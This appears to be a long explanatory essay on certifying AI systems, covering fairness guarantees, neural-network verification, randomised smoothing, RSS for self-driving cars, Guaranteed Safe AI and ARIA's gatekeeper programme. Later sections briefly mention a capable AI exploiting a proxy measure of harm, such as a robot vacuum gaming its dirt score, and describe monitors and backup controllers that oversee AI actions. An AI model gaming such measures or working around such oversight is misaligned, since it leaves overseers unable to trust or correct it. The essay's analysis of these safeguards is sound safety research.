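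Such certificates of failure are easier to use than certificates of success. A carmaker that learns of the 90% figure has good reason to reject the model, even if its cars will drive on roads that differ from the generated scenes. A high score on the same scenes would be a much weaker reason to accept the model.

### Distribution shift

All these guarantees can fail under distribution shift, which means that the cases in use differ from the data. Suppose the bank's program approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would not, in both groups. If 80% of each group would repay, it approves 66% of each. Then a factory closes, and in one group the share who would repay falls to 60%. The same program now approves 52% of that group, 14 points less than the other.

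Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that equalised odds survives this kind of shift, because the program's error rates stay the same. Demographic parity survives only in special cases, and predictive parity can also fail. Their result assumes that within each group, the data on people who would repay follows the same pattern as before, and so does the data on people who would not. A factory closure might well break this assumption by changing the incomes of people who would still repay.

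The bank can detect the 14-point gap quickly, because it needs only approval rates. A change in error rates takes longer to find, since the bank has to wait to see who repays. Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating the new repayment shares from recent applications, without waiting for outcomes, and then setting a separate cut-off for each group. This can restore demographic parity, but the bank has to know each applicant's group and treat the groups differently.

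Another remedy is to certify the model in advance for a range of conditions. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a Seldonian method by Giguere and colleagues for cases where the user knows the new population's demographic proportions, or limits on them. The wider those limits, the harder it is for any model to pass. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives guarantees over a range of demographic compositions without requiring knowledge of the population the model will be used on. Such methods don't protect against changes outside the range.

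### Small and overlapping groups

If the bank has data on 100 people in each group and measures a gap of 2 points, the upper bound on the true gap is about 32 points. Even if it measured no gap, the bank would need data on 877 people per group to certify a limit of 10 points. When a group is small, the algorithm therefore tends to return "No Solution Found", or an auditor leaves the group out and certifies the model for everyone else.

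Testing for fairness by sex and by race separately can miss unfairness entirely. A program that approved all Black men and white women and rejected all white men and Black women could have equal approval rates by sex and by race. To rule this out, the bank has to test each combination of groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, and splitting δ among them raises the requirement from 1,370 people per group to 2,306. The bank would then need about 92,000 people in total, compared with 2,740 for two groups.

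The bank can sample small groups more heavily without invalidating the bound, because it calculates each approval rate within a group. But it may have to collect sensitive information about many more people, and it may have fewer than 2,306 customers in some combinations. It could also accept a larger gap for small groups, but that would give the weakest protection to the people it has the least data on.

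### Biased labels

The safety test treats the recorded outcomes as true. Suppose lecturers marked women 0.2 points too low in the grade experiment. A model with equal prediction errors for both sexes would reproduce this 0.2-point bias and pass. More data would only raise the algorithm's statistical confidence in the wrong answer. Somebody would find the error only by comparing the grades with another measure, such as a sample of exams marked again without names.

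If re-marking showed that the bias was at most 0.03 points, the algorithm could subtract this from the tolerated 0.05 and test the model against 0.02. Testing against this tighter limit takes several times as much data. If the bias could be 0.05 or more, no model could pass.

Labels can also be missing because of earlier decisions. For example, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this problem, known as selective labels. If the bank lends to 70% of a group and 90% of those borrowers repay, then the repayment rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 63% to 93% if everyone had received a loan. The bank could narrow this range by lending to a random few of the applicants it would normally reject, though some of them would default.

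### Repeated testing

A Seldonian algorithm tests only one candidate model on the second part of the data, because repeated tests make it more likely that an unfair model passes by luck. A developer whose model fails this safety test will be tempted to adjust it and try again. If 20 models are all slightly too unfair, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

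A developer who wants 20 attempts can divide δ by 20 in advance, which raises the number of people needed from 1,370 to 2,306 per group. The developer can reuse the same test data only if they learn nothing from each test except that the model failed. A developer who also sees the bound can tune the next model to the test data, and then needs new data for a valid test.

Checking one model every month creates a similar problem. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) cites work on confidence sequences, which stay valid however often someone checks but give a wider bound at any single check. A certificate doesn't show how many attempts the model took to pass, so an assessor should ask for a record of every attempt.

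## Proving a property for every permitted input

An auditor who tests only a sample of inputs may miss the ones that fail, but a proof covering every permitted input avoids this risk. Engineers can automate such proofs for neural networks because a network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and software can calculate what those operations do to a whole range of numbers at once.

### Bounding the output

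To verify a network, an engineer chooses a region of permitted inputs and states a property that the output must have for every input in that region. A tool then searches for a counterexample or tries to prove that none exists.

A single unit of a network is enough to show how the proof works. A unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and then usually applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose a bank's program computes the score ReLU(2x − y), where x is an applicant's income and y is their debt, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The program approves any applicant who scores above 0.4. The engineer wants to know whether it approves everyone with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3.

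The score is lowest when income is lowest and debt is highest, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. It is highest in the opposite case, at 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and every score lies in [0.5, 1.1]. These two calculations are enough to prove that the program approves everyone in the region, which contains infinitely many possible applicants.

In a larger network, the tool passes each unit's range on to the next layer. This method, called interval bound propagation, can give ranges that are too wide. Suppose the network has a second unit, ReLU(x + y), which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and its output is the first unit minus the second. Subtracting the ranges gives a lowest output of 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. But the first unit reaches 0.5 only if x is 0.4, and the second reaches 0.9 only if x is 0.6, so both can't happen at once, and the true minimum is −0.2.

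If the bank needs the output to stay at or above −0.3, the tool cannot yet prove that it does. One remedy is to split the input region in two. The lower bound is −0.3 when x is between 0.4 and 0.5, and −0.2 when x is between 0.5 and 0.6, which completes the proof. Another remedy is to carry formulas through the calculation instead of ranges. Here (2x − y) − (x + y) simplifies to x − 2y, which is never below −0.2.

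Formulas stop being exact when a unit's sum could be either positive or negative, because ReLU treats the two cases differently. The tool must then approximate or handle each case separately, and 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Good tools rule out most combinations without examining them. They also search for counterexamples by starting from a permitted input and repeatedly adjusting it to bring the output closer to breaking the property. If neither the search nor the proof succeeds in time, the tool returns "unknown".

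### Robustness and individual fairness

To check robustness, an engineer takes one image and lets every colour value vary by up to a small amount, ε. The property to prove is that the network gives the same label to all the images this allows.

The same method can test a simple form of individual fairness, in which changing only a protected attribute, such as a person's sex or race, must not change the decision. This is a special case of Dwork and colleagues' criterion, with the distance between two people set to zero if they differ only in that attribute. The engineer gives the tool two copies of the network, with inputs that are identical except for that attribute, and asks whether their decisions can differ.

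Suppose the bank's score is really ReLU(2x − y + 0.05s), where s is 1 for men and 0 for women. In the region above, women score at least 0.5 and men at least 0.55, so the program approves them all regardless of sex. Outside that region, sex can change the decision. The program rejects a woman with x = 0.3 and y = 0.22, who scores 0.38, but approves a man with the same finances, who scores 0.43.

The tool has to track the two copies together. If it bounds them separately, it finds women's scores between 0.5 and 1.1 and men's between 0.55 and 1.15, and can conclude only that the scores of two otherwise identical applicants differ by at most 0.65. Subtracting one copy's formula from the other's gives the true difference, 0.05. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field's standard language for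 writing properties could not describe two runs of one network until a new version came out this year. The tool also needs the network's weights, although a bank could use a cryptographic proof to keep these from outsiders.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020, runs verification tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026, up from eight teams the year before. The main track had about 3,400 problems, and the four highest-scoring tools did as follows.

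| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote Vibecheck over two months under the direction of two researchers at Stony Brook University. One of them, Stanley Bak, also co-wrote the competition report.

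Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. Tools lose 150 points for a wrong answer and earn 10 for a right one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Many tools also use exact numbers in their calculations, whereas real networks use rounded ones, so the result for a case very close to the boundary may differ on another computer. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that separate software can check.

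The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier from 2014, and its 18 problems allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The competition also included vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, but their makers had cut them down to two or three layers. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a thousand times as many as the largest network there.

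Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One of the best robust classifiers in the competition correctly labels 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs. For 66.0% of the set, its label is correct and provably stays correct when every colour value can change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

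### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a probabilistic guarantee for networks too large for these tools. The program adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the majority label. A small change to the image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can barely alter the share of copies that receive each label.

In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved exactly how small the change has to be. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, and p is above one half, the majority stays the same for any change smaller than

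R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

The engineer estimates p from a sample, as the auditor did with 299 decisions. If 299 noisy copies of a photograph all get the label "stop sign", the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that p is at least 99%. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, R is 0.58. Changing one colour value by half its full range therefore cannot change the verdict. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over 150,528 values, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.0015 in each, which is less than half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

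The method treats the network as a black box, so it works on networks of any size, but each decision takes hundreds of runs. The formula is a theorem and only p is an estimate, so *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?* (Szyller, 2026) is too harsh in grouping the method with empirical ones, which offer no real guarantee. Szyller is right, though, that certified distances are still tiny for complex tasks.

### What the region leaves out

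People want a car to recognise a stop sign from another angle, but a region that allows only small changes to each pixel doesn't cover that. If the camera moves slightly and a black-and-white sign shifts sideways by one pixel, the picture looks the same to a person, but some pixels change from black to white, which is the largest change possible. A region that allowed every pixel to change that much would contain every image.

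Researchers can describe some movements directly. One set of competition problems covers images from a moving camera, but only for tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. Another set uses a second network to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits, so the proof covers only the slanted versions that network can produce.

Text is harder still, because a sentence can't be changed by 0.001. For one set of problems, researchers took questions such as "Am I talking to a robot?" and generated paraphrases of each. A language model turned the paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and the researchers drew the smallest box that contained them. The tool then had to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers or any paraphrase that falls outside the box, and many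 points inside the box may not match any sentence.

The fairness test has a similar gap. Suppose a bank's network receives no data on sex or race but rejects everyone from one postcode, where 80% of one ethnic group and 10% of another live. Changing an applicant's recorded race does not change the decision, so the network passes the test for every possible input. It still rejects at least 80% of the first group. Comparing the groups' approval rates would reveal this, but those rates depend on who applies, and a proof about the network alone does not include that information.

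### Limits on any verifier

Faster computers will let tools cover larger input regions, but theorems limit what any tool can do. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that always solves an NP-complete problem quickly, although a proposed solution is quick to check.

Proving such a property is difficult because a network can encode a logic puzzle. If a and b are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, so it represents "a or b". Requiring a − ReLU(2a − 1) to be zero forces a to be exactly 0 or 1, rather than a value in between. Determining whether any permitted input satisfies a long list of such conditions means solving the puzzle. The competition includes 100 networks built this way because the organisers know the answers and can check the tools against them.

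This limit assumes that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. It also concerns the worst case, so a tool may take impractically long on some networks and still solve most of the ones engineers care about, as the best tools in the competition did.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For any program Q, one can write a loan program that first runs Q and then approves the application. The loan program approves applications if and only if Q finishes, so a verifier that could always tell whether a program ever approves an application could also tell whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

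The theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory. Agarwal (2026) acknowledges in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a deployed language model, with a fixed context window and limited numerical precision, doesn't strictly meet that condition. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving a property of one particular program.

Agarwal's paper, which first appeared in March 2026, combines such results into a trilemma about verifying alignment, which roughly means that an AI system does what people want. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Agarwal argues that when alignment has to hold for every possible input, a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three.

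Part of the argument uses a toy system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave differently only between those two values, so a verifier that tests no number in that range can't tell them apart. To be sound, it has to reject both, even though the first is aligned. Testing more numbers makes the gaps between tested numbers smaller, but some gaps always remain.

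This part of the argument assumes a verifier that sees only outputs. Anyone who could read the system's parameters would see θ directly. The proof about the bank's applicants, for example, covered all of them without testing any. The trilemma still holds if P ≠ NP, because a sound, complete and tractable verifier would solve an NP-complete problem quickly. But Agarwal's claim that a second, independent barrier would remain even if P = NP holds only for verifiers that cannot read the parameters. Agarwal also assumes an exact definition of alignment, which nobody has.

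Each way out of the trilemma leaves a partial guarantee:

- Without tractability, a tool can settle every question about a small network and a bounded region, but may run for years on a hard one.
- Without completeness, a tool can prove properties quickly and answer "unknown" when its bounds are too wide.
- Without soundness, developers can test large models and estimate failure rates, accepting that they may certify a bad one.

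Agarwal illustrates the second option with a network of 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 for every input in a square region. Interval bound propagation proved this for a region covering 49% of the square but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. For the whole square, it proved only that the output was at least 0.0002. This is a limit of the simplest method, and splitting the square into smaller regions might have proved more.

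Agarwal asks developers to state which of the three they have given up and what the remaining guarantee does and does not cover. Most published safety results for language models are of the third kind.

### Cheap proofs of ordinary code

Proofs about ordinary software take much less work than they did a year ago. seL4, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of code, and proving it correct took experts years. In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make such proofs mainstream (*Prediction*).

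Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned each of the libraries' existing fuzz tests into a statement about all data and proved it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covers 239 points where data can enter the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

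OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs in the process. The proofs assume a particular type of processor, a model of how Linux behaves and a program that does one thing at a time. A library that never crashes could still return wrong answers. For one compression program in the Linux kernel, Claude proved the stronger property that the code follows its published standard.

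Other groups soon followed. On 30 October the security firm Zellic announced a machine-checked proof for a complete program on the x86 processors common in PCs and servers (Leip 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). In November *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues 2026) described how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of these properties is that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.

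This is strong evidence that proving things about ordinary code now takes far less work, but it doesn't make a neural network's judgements any easier to verify. A bank could prove that its loan software never crashes, and the model inside could still reject people unfairly.

### The specification becomes the weak point

When proofs take little effort to produce, most of the remaining risk lies in what people choose to prove. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that a computer checks the proof, but people still have to check the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker. The DeepMind proofs contain about 6.5 million lines that nobody needs to read, but someone has to read the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that the proofs depend on.

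In Keles's view, anyone can read a bug report and see whether the fault is real, but a claim about all inputs can fail because of one mistake in a definition. Readers used to assume that verified software had sensible definitions because experts had spent years on it and risked their reputations, and others had reviewed the work. Some of that software still had bugs. AI now produces far more proofs than those experts could review, so Keles wants people to name the properties proved and the assumptions behind them instead of calling software "formally verified".

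Keles also compares software to a car. The engine has exact requirements, but no formula defines a good seat. Software likewise gets harder to specify the closer it comes to its users. Fairness and respect for autonomy, like a good seat, are hard to define exactly.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, show how easily a specification can go wrong. They work for a company that sells verification, but their example is easy to check. Researchers gave an AI tool the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool translated this into Lean and declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never applies and Lean accepts the false statement as true. In another test they cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as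 the original.

The same mistake could make any model look fair. Suppose the bank's application form asks for sex and title, and the specification permits only forms on which men are "Mr" and women are "Ms". The fairness property compares pairs of permitted forms that differ only in sex, but no such pair exists because the title would have to change too. The tool finds no counterexample and reports that the property holds, even for a program that rejects every woman. The bank could catch this by testing the specification on a program like that before using it on the real one.

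## Showing that a system is safe in its surroundings

A bank can prove that its loan program ignores an applicant's sex without knowing anything about the world outside the bank. A self-driving car's safety depends on what other drivers do and how quickly the car can brake, so a proof that it is safe needs a mathematical description of both. Engineers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, published one in 2017, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

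### Careful driving as a formula

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted an alternative to test driving. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Checking this by test driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat it whenever they changed the car's planning software.

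They began instead with the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts work out what is reasonable case by case. RSS replaces this with formulas for five rules, which cover hitting cars from behind, cutting in, right of way, poor visibility and avoiding accidents that others are about to cause. The first rule requires a car to stay at least this far behind the one in front:

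d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is its maximum acceleration in that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

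Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The gap must then be at least 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m. If engineers assume that the rear car can brake at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 36.75 m and the required gap falls to 22 m.

The choice of b and B also determines how many cars fit on the road. The last column below assumes that every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

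| Hardest braking by front car (B) | Weakest braking by rear car (b) | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,667 |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,587 |
| 10 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,429 |
| No limit | 4 m/s² | 65.4 m | 1,023 |

In the last row, the rear car treats every car ahead as stationary. Nothing the front car does while moving forward can then cause a crash, but the lane carries less than half as much traffic as in the first row. The first row is riskier if its assumptions are wrong. If the rear car keeps the 22 m gap but its worn tyres limit braking to 4 m/s², it can hit the front car at about 44 km/h.

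Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, and accept that the values could differ between human and robot drivers or between dry and icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS permits assertive but not aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a society accepts. A regulator who chooses b and B therefore decides how much risk people should bear for shorter journeys.

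### What the proof covers

Once the gap falls below d, RSS allows the rear car to accelerate at up to a during the response time, then requires it to brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Before the cars can collide, the gap must first shrink to d, when the rear car still has just enough room to stop. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small, so the rear car never hits the front one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of this part of RSS for cars moving along a lane.

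RSS aims to guarantee that the car will never cause an accident. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because on a busy motorway with vehicles on all sides, the car in the middle can't stop the others from hitting it. If two cars collide, whichever failed to make the required response is responsible. If all road users responded correctly and all the assumptions held, there would be no collisions.

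This guarantee is useful to a manufacturer facing a lawsuit, and it also protects the people in the car ahead. A passenger may care less about who is to blame for a crash than about whether she gets hurt. RSS partly addresses this with its fifth rule, which requires a car to avoid an accident that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another.

The guarantee also covers only the car's decisions. It assumes that the sensors have detected the car ahead and that the brakes work. Existing car standards deal with faults in hardware and software, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car without such faults could still crash into everything by making bad decisions.

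### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar kind of guarantee for much more capable AI systems. Wing, Seshia and Russell are among the paper's 17 authors. The proposal has three parts:

- A world model predicts what would happen as a result of the system's outputs.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
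- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

RSS fits this pattern on a small scale. Its world model consists of the cars' positions, speeds and limits on braking and acceleration. Its specification rules out causing a collision, and people or a theorem prover can verify the argument.

A guarantee about harm to people needs far more. Suppose a care robot carries hot soup to someone in bed. A specification that covers only the robot's inputs and outputs could limit its speed, but it could not cover burns, because they happen to the person. The world model has to include how soup spills, how hot it is when it reaches the skin and what the person might do. Since nobody can predict when she will reach for the bowl, the model can list all the movements she might make, without giving their probabilities,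 and the verifier has to check every one. RSS treats the front car in the same way, allowing for any braking up to B.

The specification has to make clear whether a mild scald counts as harm, and whether the robot caused it if she knocked the bowl herself. It also needs a maximum acceptable probability of harm, such as one burn in 100,000 meals. Dalrymple and colleagues say society should ideally set such limits by collective deliberation. They also want the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, to err on the side of caution.

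One simple way to allow for mistakes in the model is to put a limit on how likely they are. Suppose a robot provably meets its specification in the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The robot then meets the specification in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If it takes one step per second and ε is one in a million, this minimum is 99.6% for an hour, 92% for a day and practically zero for a year. The robot may do much better, but the proof doesn't show it. Somebody also has to estimate ε by comparing the model with the world, since a proof inside the model can't supply it.

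### How Britain's programme changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, built a programme around these ideas. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only within agreed limits. The most capable AI systems available would help experts model a setting such as a power grid, write the specification and search for proofs. People would audit the model of the grid, and a separate program would check the proofs.

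The plan had three parts, covering tools, machine learning and applications. Dalrymple hoped a successful demonstration would help persuade the world's main AI developers to use superhuman systems only with such guarantees.

By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a different plan. She explains in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools that help large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA still hopes to extend the work to power grids, transport and medical devices later.

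Starting with cybersecurity makes the modelling problem easier, because for many security properties the world model can describe a processor and what an attacker can do without describing a human body. But it postpones the hardest part of the original plan, which was to guarantee what happens to people and physical systems.

Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to show people edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification. The evidence suggests they will need this help. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies of AI agents built on language models, finds that formal specifications translated from ordinary language often lose the original meaning, as the AI-written mathematics did.

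The programme also covers the question of whose preferences a specification expresses. A proof that a grid controller keeps blackouts below some limit does not show whether a hospital, a factory or a village should lose power first. ARIA is looking for ways to let the people affected deliberate about such choices and to combine their preferences.

Even a good specification may not make a gatekeeper useful. The same review discusses a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most of their unsafe actions did not reliably lead them to complete tasks safely. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight and then tries to pay for a new one with somebody else's card. A gatekeeper that blocks the payment prevents a theft but leaves the customer without a flight.

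### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of Guaranteed Safe AI, argues that proofs apply to symbols and that any model of the physical world is only a rough approximation. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to check the design of its landing computer. They did not prove that the landing would succeed, or that the software would keep working despite a faulty transistor.

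Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the data such models need. He thinks researchers would have to simulate how a new virus affects a human body over several years to prove that a machine that makes DNA can't produce anything harmful. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be vague as long as it isn't wrong. For example, it might only set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, without predicting the temperature itself. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. Building such a model takes much less data than making an exact prediction.

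This is a good answer for many engineering problems, and RSS shows that it can work. But somebody still has to find a limit that holds in practice. If engineers assume that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s² and one brakes at 10, the gap of 40.4 m may be 5 m too short. Assuming a higher limit extends the proof to harder braking, but the car then has to keep a longer gap and obstructs traffic more.

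Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. To show that a virus can't infect people, researchers could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the biology such proposals require is wildly beyond the state of the art. Ammann agrees that it is too hard for now, but expects AI to speed up the work. Her test is much easier than simulating a whole body, but it covers less. A DNA sequence that codes for a poison could pass, because a poison can harm people without infecting their cells.

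Dickson also objects that supporters promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may allow a small probability of harm. This corrects Dickson's description of the proposal, but a limit of 1% is no more reliable than a limit of zero if the model behind it leaves out a common cause of harm.

If guarantees hold only for short periods, as Dickson expects, a backup controller can make them more useful. The main AI controls the system only while the backup could still bring it to safety, so the verifier has to check only a few steps ahead. A monitor can also compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to the backup when they differ. This works well for a delivery robot that can simply stop, but it is harder for a ventilator, because the backup must also keep the patient breathing.

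Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that people would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

Her more general defence is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit. That is an advantage when people can test them. A regulator can measure how hard cars brake, but would find it much harder to check that a model of the human body contains every important route to injury.

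### Can anyone define harm?

Some harms are hard to define even when people understand the physical events. Dickson's example is misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context. To predict this, a model would need information about who will see the photograph and what they already believe.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is a vague predicate. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may also depend on many facts about the user's life. If engineers use a simpler measure in place of harm, a capable AI may exploit it, as the robot vacuum cleaner did with its score for dirt. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target.

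One suggested way around this is to write the specification in logic but let a neural network decide what counts as harm, which has the same drawback as using a classifier to detect manipulation. Another is to have AI systems criticise a draft specification or find cases where two drafts give different answers, so that people can decide which answer they intended.

In reply, Ammann proposes that engineers list the conditions a system must avoid in one particular setting, instead of defining harm in general. For example, a power grid operator can specify safe ranges for voltage and frequency without a theory of human welfare. Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended, and considers it less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do. Her proposal answers much of Dickson's objection by excluding the cases he is most worried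 about. It also excludes chatbots, which are among the most widely used AI products.

### Safety as a property of the whole organisation

Engineers who study accidents have another objection, which would apply even if every program were correct. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people who operate, manage and regulate it. Safety is different from reliability. A car that never starts is unreliable but unlikely to hit anyone, and a reliable part does what its designers specified even if that is the wrong thing to do.

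One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the jolt from the legs unfolding had probably produced a false signal that the craft had landed. The software later acted on this signal and shut down the engines about 40 m above the ground. The legs and the software had both worked as designed, but nobody had included the false signal in the software's requirements. Proving that the program met those requirements would therefore not have saved the lander, though a proof that used a model of the legs might have.

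Leveson describes safety as a problem of control. Regulators set limits for companies, managers set limits for engineers and operators, and operators and software control the machine. Each level needs accurate information about the one below it, and accidents happen when these controls are missing or fail. Roel Dobbe applied her ideas to AI in 2022. He argues that model design alone cannot make an AI system safe, and that a hazard analysis has to include the setting, the people affected and the institutions responsible.

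In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. US investigators found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one and did too little to check that the remaining driver was paying attention.

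A world model could in principle include a distracted driver. Modelling the company is harder, because its managers can change the staffing or the rules after the engineers have finished the proof. The proof would then rely on assumptions about the company that are no longer true.

### What component proofs can still do

Defenders of formal methods reply that proofs about components remove known causes of accidents, even if they don't make the whole system safe. The best evidence comes from HACMS, a US military research programme. According to Ammann, its verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system core, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The attackers lost some of the routes they would normally have used, but this does not show that the helicopter was safe to fly.

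Newer projects are attempting similar work with AI. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to prove that about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program in the Linux kernel that sets up encrypted connections, follow their specification and make no memory errors. Researchers are also considering whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the computers that run AI. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) presents a study of this question, and in June 2026 Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of formal-methods experts.

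*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* accepts that a computer system with one verified part can still fail in another part, as lean-zip did. Hatfield-Dodds likewise welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

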